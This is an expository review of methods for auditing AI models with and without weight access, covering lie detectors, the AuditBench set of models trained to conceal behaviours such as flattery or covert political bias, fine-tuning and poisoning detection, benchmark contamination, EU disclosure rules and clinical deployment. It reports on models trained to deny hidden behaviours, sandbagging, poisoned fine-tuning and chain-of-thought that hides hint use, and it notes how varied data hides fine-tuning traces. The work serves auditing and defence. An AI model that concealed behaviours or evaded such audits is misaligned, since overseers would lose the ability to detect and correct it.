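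The hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer after that raised it by 0.01 or less. With this one layer, the auditor reached 0.92 from 100 example replies and 0.98 from 3,000. Without any hidden layers, it reached 0.90 from 3,000 examples. The benefit differed between models. From the text alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, where the deeper layers also continued to improve the score.

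Goyal and colleagues then tried the same detectors on other kinds of lie. In one, the model denied knowing something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it gave a different answer when the user had stated such a purpose than it gave in neutral circumstances. In a third, it contradicted how it had consistently described itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. For the changed answers, detectors for two of the models did no better than chance, and detectors with access to hidden layers did somewhat worse than those using token probabilities alone. Training on more examples also tended to make the detectors slightly worse at new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues plausibly suggest that the detectors did worse because they had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive.

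This seriously limits what a regulator could do with activations, because nobody knows in advance what kind of lie a deployed model might tell. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to black-box methods, because the auditor network received the text only as compressed counts of words and word pieces, without their order, and couldn't ask follow-up questions. A strong language model that read the replies and questioned the speaker might have needed the hidden layers less. Goyal and colleagues also read the trade-offs between access, queries and computing power from plots that show the best of 64 runs for each combination. These plots are better evidence of which resource matters than of exactly how many queries could replace a layer.

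### When queries were enough

In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang directly compared weight access with querying. They simulated patients with a type of bleeding around the brain and trained networks of up to 38,401 weights to predict who would die within a month. In some networks they planted a relationship that medical knowledge wouldn't suggest, such as a risk that rises once a certain laboratory value exceeds 6. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to explain what each network computed.

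In both main conditions, Astra had the network's predictions and could run calculations. In one of them it also had the network's weights. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that contained one, and reported none in the 21 runs on networks that didn't. It was as accurate with the predictions alone as with the weights. When Astra had the weights but no way to run calculations, it became unreliable on networks of a few thousand weights.

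Liu and Yang also trained a network on faulty records. They lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, as if families had taken dying patients home and nobody had recorded the deaths. Astra found this group, with the correct age limit, in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. A short program that tried combinations of patient characteristics found nearly the same group in under a second, with the age limit at 70. But Liu and Yang had designed its search knowing what sort of group to look for.

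Repairing the network was the only task that required the weights, and Astra did this less well. It corrected most of the error for the women farmers, but changed the predictions for other patients more than the instructions allowed. A simple program did slightly better.

A hospital that buys a small prediction model of this kind could therefore have it audited without asking the vendor for the weights. The result doesn't extend far beyond such models. These networks had 11 to 20 inputs, and their predictions changed smoothly as the inputs changed, so an auditor with a computer could explore them thoroughly. The inputs to a chatbot are whole texts, and changing one word can change the answer completely. Most combinations of network and condition also had only three runs. Liu and Yang compare their result with another study of small clinical networks, by Nusrat and Nusrat, in which an auditor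 with no tools and a limited number of queries did worse than one who read the weights. Liu and Yang conclude that the outcome depends on how much computation and how many queries the auditor can use, not on whether the weights are visible.

### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

The largest comparison on language models comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained four versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to show each one. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a more effective method for half of each group.

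The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model and set its general instructions, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It ended by making ten guesses and succeeded if one described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per model with each tool.

Three of the tools control the text that the model continues. *Prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's reply. *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* gives the model plain text with no conversation around it. Each tool had a simple version, which the investigator operated itself, and an assisted version, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts for it.

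| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, simple version | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, assisted version | 51.6% |
| User sampling, assisted version | 53.2% |
| Text completion, assisted version | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The other tools that used the model's internals had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations they made almost no difference, and on models with the stronger training against confession they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Honesty steering hurt results because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these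 false confessions.

Internal tools did help with some behaviours. One model argued against the regulation of AI, but only when someone mentioned specific legislation. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs. The investigator succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to concepts related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally towards everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find this, but assisted user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic and the investigator followed this up.

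These results depend on how well one fairly weak investigator used each tool, as well as on how much information the tool provided. In two thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, the investigator never tried it. Sometimes it had the right evidence but didn't follow it up. For example, when a sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to programming competitions, the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might learn more from the internal tools. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle also read activations from only 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered a behaviour that depends on a specific context. AuditBench didn't include patching, gradient-based attacks or further training, all of which involve changing something and observing the effect.

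Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues classify prefilling, user sampling and text completion as black-box tools because they don't use the model's internals. But all three require control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. People who run downloaded weights have this control because their own software puts the text together. An ordinary chat window doesn't provide it. A commercial programming interface provides it only if the developer has chosen to offer it for that model, and the developer can withdraw it later. An auditor who settles for a normal chat account because black-box methods did best in AuditBench would therefore have the tools that achieved 35.5%, not those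 that achieved 58.0%. The request for access should mention prefilling and raw text completion by name, since a developer can grant both without releasing the weights.

### Finding out what fine-tuning changed

A hospital may receive a model adapted from a well-known open-weight model, with no reliable account of the changes. Researchers disagree about whether it's better to look for the changes in the model's internals or in its outputs.

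The best evidence for internals comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or invented facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with that material, and calculated the average difference between their activations at each of the first few tokens:

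δ = average of (h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original)

Steering the fine-tuned model with this difference made it bring up the subject of its training when answering other questions. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model trained on false baking facts wrote about cake.

They then gave this evidence to an investigator based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator that had 50 prompts but no evidence. For detailed descriptions, the rates were 30% with the evidence and 1% without it.

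Minder and colleagues warn against expecting this in practice. The traces seem to be a form of overfitting that occurs because every training example has the same subject. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning material with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no investigator averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising only the general topic. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A company that adapted a model with varied data, or that wanted to hide what it had done, would probably be much harder to catch.

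Later work suggests that the investigator without internals did badly partly because it saw so little of the model's output. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, a paper that Minder co-wrote, used the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it picks one. At each position in ordinary web text, they calculated

Δ(token) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original

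and counted which tokens most often had the largest increases. After training on baking, for instance, a model may give "cake" a slightly higher score in a text about something else, though not high enough for the word to appear. On the same benchmark, this method beat the activation differences at every mixture of data, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning material. On models with deliberately implanted biases, it found words related to about a third of them without looking for any in particular.

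*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about poisoned models. The attacker adds a few examples to the fine-tuning data so that the model inserts certain content whenever it performs a certain task, such as naming a particular place in every short poem. There is no trigger word to search for. The auditor compares the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on 141 tasks, picks the three where they differ most, and looks for phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the original's. Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models and found that comparing hidden states or attention activations was no better at locating the poisoned task than comparing next-token probabilities. The method assumes that the poisoned task is on the auditor's list, and it can't detect content that appears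 only occasionally.

Sun and colleagues call their method black-box, but it needs the probabilities of at least the five most likely tokens at each position, which Casper and colleagues would count as grey-box access. *Diff Mining* needs the scores for the whole vocabulary. Both methods also need the original model. Anyone can obtain all of this if the fine-tuned model has open weights and the original is published. If the fine-tuned model is closed, the auditor depends on the developer to supply the scores for both versions.

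These results don't show how useful it is to compare the weight files themselves. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one method, which subtracts the original weights from the new ones and extracts the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer most. Its developers tested it on backdoors and measured how many triggered inputs it caught. Minder and colleagues tested their method on models without backdoors and had a language model grade the investigator's descriptions, so the two sets of figures can't be compared.

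An auditor who has only a model's written answers can miss even large changes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that work from answers alone. In the simpler method, a language model reads two models' answers to the same 1,000 user prompts and summarises the differences. In the other, a sparse autoencoder is attached to a separate model that reads the answers. The two did about equally well, but this isn't evidence against using internals, because neither method examines the internals of the models being compared. On two versions of Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected an undocumented increase in the use of tables, from 0.7% of answers in the older version to 13.9% in the newer one.

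Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They detected shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated the assumption in the answers they collected. Few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to, and even on those it rarely acted on the assumption. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, though they didn't test this. Prompts designed to bring out assumptions about gender might also have worked, but an auditor would have had to suspect the problem first.

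## Weight access compared with documentation and training data

Both of Kempf and colleagues' methods failed to detect that a model assumed every user was a woman. One line about its training data would have revealed this. Developers know such things because they chose the data, hired the people who graded the answers and saw all the test results. An outsider with the weights can recover some of this knowledge, but much of it is not in the weights.

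### Facts that only the developer has

Suppose the regulator investigating the clinic's chatbot has both the weights and the developer's model card. The table lists claims the card might contain and how much the weights would help the regulator check each one.

| Claim in the model card | What the regulator can check with the weights |
|---|---|
| The model has 8 billion parameters | All of it, by counting them |
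| It scores 81% on a public medical exam | All of it, by repeating the exam with the same settings |
| The training data contained no patient records | Part of it. If the model recites a record, the claim is false, but if it doesn't, the claim may still be false |
| Doctors graded the example answers | Nothing. The grades affected the weights, but the graders' names and instructions did not |
| The model is for office work, not medical advice | Whether it gives medical advice, but not what the developer intended |
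| The model makes mistakes with brand names of drugs | Whether it does, but not when the developer found out |
| The card reports every medical test the developer ran | Nothing |

Many chatbots learn partly from people who grade their answers. If the graders of the clinic's model preferred short, confident replies, training may have taught it to leave out warnings. A researcher with the weights might discover that the model favours confident replies, but she couldn't tell from them whether the developer had told the graders to reward confidence or the graders had been in a hurry. The developer would need to know which it was before hiring the same graders again.

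Responsibility for a model's mistakes depends partly on what the developer knew and documented about its intended uses and failures, which the weights don't show. Suppose that in June a clinic offers patients a model that makes mistakes about blood thinners. The clinic has to explain that decision if the developer had warned about the mistakes in March, but if the developer knew in March and wrote nothing, the developer has to explain why it gave no warning.

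Tests that a developer ran but left out are especially hard to reconstruct. Suppose a new model is exactly as good at medicine as the previous one, and the developer compares the two on twenty medical tests. By chance, the new model will probably score higher on about ten. If the developer publishes only those ten in the model card, the card will be misleading even though an auditor with the weights can reproduce every result. She can run other tests, but she has no way of knowing that the developer had already run them.

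### Working back from a model to its training data

Researchers have developed ways to infer training data from a model. In *extraction*, a tester gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A long match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. Even a model that could guess each token of an unseen text correctly half the time would have less than a one in a quadrillion chance (0.5⁵⁰) of getting 50 tokens in a row right. But a match doesn't show where the developer got the text. A passage from a medical textbook could have come from the book or from a website that quotes it. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the text was absent, because models memorise only a small part of their training data word for word.

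A *membership test* checks whether the model predicts a text suspiciously well. It uses the average loss per token,

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every p is 0.5, L is 0.69, and if every p is 0.9, L is 0.11. Texts from the training data tend to have a lower loss than similar texts from elsewhere. But any model will give "take two tablets with food" a low loss, so the tester needs a comparison, such as another model's loss on the same text or the same model's loss on a paraphrase. If the comparison is poor, so is the test. It also requires the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies. Anyone with the weights can calculate these, while the developer of a closed model may not offer them.

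Some of the best evidence on what outsiders can infer about a model's training data comes from contamination, which occurs when the data contains questions from a test that researchers later use to grade the model. Where the training data is public, researchers can check these inferences by searching it for the test questions.

A model may score higher on test questions that were in its training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, estimates that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, appear word for word in the training data of Ai2's OLMo-2. OLMo-2 scored 6.2 points higher on these questions, though only 0.3 points higher on those in the social sciences. Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data is private, also scored higher on them, by 14.2 points in the humanities. The report leaves open whether Llama trained on the same questions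 or the questions are just easier.

Contamination can also leave scores unchanged. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later model, says that the school mathematics test GSM8K had leaked completely into the data, yet training on it didn't improve the model's score on that test. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately contaminated a small Qwen model by training it on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six complete tests. The model averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. But on one of the six, a mathematics competition, both versions scored 77.5%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so a high score isn't a reliable sign of contamination either.

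Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that tests for memorisation usually rely on matching strings of text, so they will probably miss a training example that poses the same problem in different words. When the training data is public, they think it is better to search it directly.

Someone who has only the weights can sometimes show that a text was in the training data, but can hardly ever show that it wasn't. This is awkward for regulators, because people often want assurance that the developer left certain data out.

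### How much developers disclose

Most information about a model's origins has to come from its developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclosed about their main models as of May 2025. It scored each company on 100 one-point indicators, of which 34 covered how the company built the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by 9.7 points.

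A company gets a point for disclosing information, whether or not the information is correct. In some cases, it can get the point by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does.

The average score was 41. The individual scores give an average of about 50 for the five companies whose main model had open weights, and about 35 for the eight others. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. The correlation depends on two of the open companies, IBM with 95 points and AI21 Labs with 66. The three best-known open developers, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) and Meta (between the two), all came in the bottom half. The median was higher for the closed developers, at 37, than for the open ones, at 32. Amazon and Mistral counted as closed, but both have since released large open-weight models, so the comparison might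 look different today.

The scores on individual topics are more informative than the totals. The table gives the percentage of indicators that the three large open developers and two leading closed ones satisfied.

| Topic | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic (closed) | OpenAI (closed) | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model, such as its architecture | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 38 |
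| How the company acquired its data | 17 | 17 | 33 | 25 | 8 | 31 |
| Size and content of the data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Risks | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 32 |
| Safeguards added in training | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 37 |

Publishing usable weights means disclosing the architecture, but it doesn't require disclosing anything about the training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored 20% for the data's size and content, all of it for disclosing the size. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more about risks and safeguards. A hospital choosing between an open and a closed model might therefore find better safety documentation for the closed one, even though it can't inspect that model's weights.

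None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Twelve published results from tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Wan and colleagues also found that model cards and technical reports generally left out essential information about the model.

Copyright lawsuits may discourage companies from describing their data, and companies may keep quiet about computing power because they compete on it. But disclosure is still possible. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on how it built its model, and reported that the model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

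The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the steep fall since then may come from changes to the index, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made several others stricter, and added four companies. But companies have also become less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did so in 2025.

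### The European Union's exemption

European law accepts published weights as a partial substitute for documentation. Article 53 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires them to:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it and the results, and give it to the authorities on request;
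- inform companies that build the model into their own products about its capabilities and limitations;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

A provider doesn't have to keep the technical documentation or inform other companies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and usage information. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risks of the most capable or influential models.

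The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments gave companies more time to meet some of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change Article 53. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), confirms that the amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

Many downloadable models may not qualify for the exemption. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require extra permission above a certain number of users. The provider also can't charge for access to the model.

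Systemic risk is harder for an outsider to judge. Under Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the threshold at about

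10²⁵ / (6 × 55 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³

or 30 trillion training tokens. An expert can work out the 55 billion from the published files, but not the number of training tokens. To find out whether a provider is exempt from documentation, the authorities may therefore need documentation.

The Act justifies the exemption partly by the contribution that open models make to research and economic growth. It also treats a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption also makes practical sense, because companies that have a model's weights can run their own tests, whereas those that build products on a closed model depend on its developer for information. A small team that gives its model away would struggle to answer questions from everyone who downloads it. Exempt providers must still publish some documentation. The Commission's guidelines specify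 that the usage information should cover the model's capabilities and limitations, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the technical means of building it into other systems.

The case against the exemption starts with the lawmakers' own view, given on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, that open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or about compliance with copyright. This is why exempt providers still have to publish a summary of their training data. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards*, which cites a draft of the Act, objects that the conditions for the exemption don't mention training datasets, so developers have no regulatory incentive to release them. The compulsory summary only partly answers this objection, because nobody can search it for a particular document.

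The admission about data applies equally to records of training and testing. An authority with the weights can run any test it likes, but it can't find out which tests the developer ran, what they showed, or how the developer responded. The exemption makes sense for information a company could get by running the model, but much less sense for these records. A narrower exemption could free open developers from supporting other companies while still requiring them to keep records for the authorities. This would burden small teams, but a developer that tests its model should already have most of the records. The Index suggests that the large open developers won't volunteer them, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta satisfied at most one of the five indicators on risks.

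### What full release adds

Ai2 releases its Olmo models' weights along with their training data, code, checkpoints and evaluations. Researchers can therefore trace an answer to text that may have influenced it. Suppose an Olmo model had recommended ibuprofen to the man on warfarin. A researcher could use infini-gram, Ai2's search engine for very large text collections, to search the training data for the longest distinctive phrases in the answer, then read the documents that contain them. She might find hundreds of forum posts that recommend ibuprofen for back pain and never mention blood thinners.

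These posts would suggest a cause but not prove it. The model may have learned the advice from documents that worded it differently, and a common phrase may match thousands of documents that had no effect on this answer. A better test would be to go back to an earlier checkpoint, continue the training without the posts, and ask the question again. The researcher would need the data, the training code, the checkpoint and a lot of computing power.

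Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside studies that used Ai2's releases. The studies covered demographic bias in clinical applications, whether models rely on information that matches their stated knowledge cutoff dates, how models reason about drug names, and whether reworded test questions inflate scores. Ai2 considers a fully open model essential to all of them, but this is true of only half of the study on reworded questions, by Spiesberger and colleagues.

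Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for problems that match a test question in content but not in wording. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing. To find such pairs, they took a 1% sample of the data from the early stages of training and all the data from the later stages, 260 gigabytes of text in total, and converted it into vectors that represent meaning. They then picked out the passages closest to each test question and had a language model judge whether learning to solve one problem would be enough to solve the other.

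Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one match in Ai2's training data for every question in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of harder programming problems. Ai2 had tried to remove test questions from the data, but when the researchers applied its published method to the matching pairs, it caught only 5.8% of those for CodeForces and 0.1% of those for MBPP. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported results. Ai2 has since fixed that error, which outsiders could hardly have found without the data.

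The study also measured how such data affects a model. Spiesberger and colleagues wrote new versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and trained Olmo 3 on them. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves of the test, including the half it hadn't seen in training. It didn't improve on a related test, but it scored close to chance on that one anyway. When they added only four reworded questions per 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR still rose by 10 to 11 points.

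That figure doesn't show how much contamination inflated Olmo's published scores, because Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions in the data they searched. They got similar gains with Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, whose training data is private, by comparing copies of the same model trained with and without the reworded questions. The weights were therefore enough to measure the effect of contamination, but the researchers needed a fully open model's training data to find out how common it was.

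### Checking a claim against the weights

Weights can still show that a developer's claim about its training data is probably false. Suppose the developer of the clinic's model writes in the model card that the training data did not include a certain medical exam, whose 1,000 questions were published in one file, in random order. If the model never trained on that file, the published order should be no easier for it to predict than any other order.

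The regulator's expert runs the model on the file and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the tokens. She then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation, 99 times in all. A sum closer to zero means a better prediction. The results might be:

| Order of the questions | Sum of log probabilities |
|---|---|
| Published order | −61,240 |
| Best of the 99 shuffled orders | −61,395 |
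| Average of the 99 shuffled orders | −61,480 |

The published order ranks first among the 100 orders. If the claim were true, each order would have the same chance of ranking first, so this result would occur only one time in a hundred. With 999 shuffles, the expert could lower that to one in a thousand. If the file is too long for the model to process at once, she can split it into blocks and shuffle the questions within each block. A developer could supply the same probabilities without releasing the weights, but the expert would have to trust the developer's figures.

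She also has to check that the published order was random. If the authors had grouped the questions by topic, that order might be easier for any model to predict, and she would have to shuffle only within topics. Even a sound result wouldn't prove that the developer lied, because the developer could have unknowingly included the file in the training data along with millions of other web pages.

If the published order had come 40th, the claim would have passed this test, but the developer might still have trained on shuffled or reworded questions. The expert would then have to ask how the developer searched its data for the exam and what it removed.

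## What downstream users can do with weights

A clinic that runs a downloaded model has evidence that neither the developer nor an outside expert has: its patients' questions, its own instructions to the chatbot, and what happened to the patients afterwards. The clinic can answer most of its questions about the model by testing it. Having the weights helps mainly because the clinic can keep the model unchanged and control exactly what text goes into it. The patients don't have this evidence or control, so they depend on whatever explanation the clinic gives them.

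### The model and the deployed system

The published model is only one part of the chatbot a patient uses. The clinic's software adds instructions and earlier messages to each question, and may add passages that a search program finds in the clinic's documents. A filter may then block or change the answer. Any of these can change the chatbot's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

The man with the bad back might mention warfarin in his first message, then ask about parking, opening hours and a prescription before asking about painkillers. If the software drops the oldest messages once a conversation gets too long, the model may not receive the word "warfarin" along with the painkiller question. An expert who downloads the same model and puts both in one message may get a safe answer and conclude, perhaps correctly, that the model is fine. The man could still get unsafe advice, because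 the software he uses leaves out what he said about warfarin.

The two can differ in many other ways. An instruction to answer in under forty words may lead the model to leave out a warning. A retrieved leaflet written for people who take no other medicine may outweigh what the model learned in training. Chat models are trained with particular markers around each message, and a mistake in these can make the answers worse. The clinic may also run a compressed copy of the model. Even with the same file and settings, a busy server may give different answers at different times, because it processes several requests together and the grouping affects how it rounds numbers.

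To find out which part caused a bad answer, the clinic can give the logged question to the bare model and then add the parts back one at a time. This can miss problems that arise only when parts are combined. For example, the word limit and the leaflet might each be harmless alone but together leave no room for the warning. Four parts that can each be on or off give 16 combinations, and a clinic with the weights can try them all. A customer of a closed model can vary its own instructions and documents, but not any hidden ones that the provider adds.

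### A procedure for deployers

The clinic should first settle on one version of the model by keeping its own copy of the weights and recording a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. It also has to save the tokenizer, the message template, its instructions, the document collection, the filter, the settings and the version of the software that runs the model. Otherwise, in a year's time, it will be unable to reproduce an answer even with the right weights.

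The next step is to test the whole system on local cases. A public medical exam won't contain the brand names, abbreviations and spelling mistakes of this clinic's patients. Nurses and pharmacists should write the cases or choose them from past requests, agree on the right answers, and decide in advance which errors are unacceptable. It helps to set some cases aside for a final check, because staff who adjust the instructions until all the others pass may have fixed only those cases.

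After each change, the clinic runs the same cases again and compares the results one by one. Suppose it has 500 cases, and an update raises the number of right answers from 450 to 460. The new version might have corrected 20 answers and introduced 10 new errors. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 30 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. The 10 new errors matter more than the total. If two of them leave out a warning for patients on blood thinners that the old version gave, the clinic should reject the update.

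Logs have to record the full text that the model received, since the patient's question alone wouldn't show that the software had dropped the word "warfarin". They should also record the answer, the version, the settings, and what the staff did next. The logs are health records, so the clinic has to restrict access to them and delete them once the time for complaints has passed.

Inspecting the model's internals comes last, and only if the tests leave a question that inspection can answer. Suppose the bare model doesn't warn about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, however the clinic words the question. The clinic can add this interaction to its instructions and test again. If the model now warns about this pair but not about other dangerous pairs, the clinic has to choose between listing many interactions and training the model further. Knowing whether the model already represents the other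 interactions but doesn't use them would help the clinic choose, and an expert could investigate this by changing the model's activations.

### A blinded test of an automated auditor

Few clinics employ someone who can audit a model, so they may be tempted to ask another model to do it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested how well this works when the auditor can only send queries. Their earlier study used simulated networks, but this one used models trained on real patient data from the International Stroke Trial, which had 19,435 participants. They trained four kinds of model on the patients who joined first: logistic regression, two methods that add up many small decision rules, and a neural network. Each kind predicted two outcomes from 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, which gave eight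 clean models.

They then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age. The subgroup flaw lowered the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which were flawed. It could write code to run a model on invented patients and analyse the predictions, but it couldn't see the weights. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its reports before the first run, and a program applied them.

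Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), typically in about 16 minutes. All three misses were on the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the effective sample size is 24 flaws, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

The false alarms were a bigger problem. Astra reported 1,132 problems, of which the program could check 1,089 against the model's behaviour.

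| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present in the model, but too small to count | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. They sorted the failures into these groups only after seeing the results. Most of the small problems were real steps in models whose output changes in steps. Their median size was 0.15 in log-odds, enough to raise a risk of 20% to about 22.5%, which is probably too small a change for a doctor to want to hear about each one.

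In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra listed the planted flaw first, so a clinic that knew its model had a serious flaw could start with the first problem on the list. But Astra also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem listed passed the program's check in only 6 of those runs, and in 11 the program found no sign of it. The clinic should therefore have a program check each report on the model before a person reads it, which requires only more queries.

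Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws and raised no false alarms. It was almost certain to succeed, because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it and its standards were at least as strict as those of the check. Astra's instructions also named those three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show what Astra would find without being told what to look for.

Weights made little difference in the one comparison that included them. Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. The formulas for the two clean neural networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't. They were accurate, but with a median of 128 terms they were too long for any clinician to take in.

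The clinic also can't assume that a relationship in its model holds among patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. A doctor who read the list as medical knowledge would mostly be learning noise. The models in the study had 25 inputs, so the results don't show that an automated auditor would find 96% of a chatbot's faults.

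### What end users are told

The man who asks about painkillers and the nurse who sorts requests both use the chatbot directly, so the explanation they are most likely to get is the chatbot's own. It may be a chain of thought, which is text that many models write before they answer, or a reply to the question "Why did you say that?" The reply can't have caused the answer because it comes afterwards, but the chain of thought could have, and researchers have tried to find out how often it does.

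The usual experiment puts a hint in the prompt. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions. Their written reasoning justified the choice but almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes similar cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although it had demonstrably used one.

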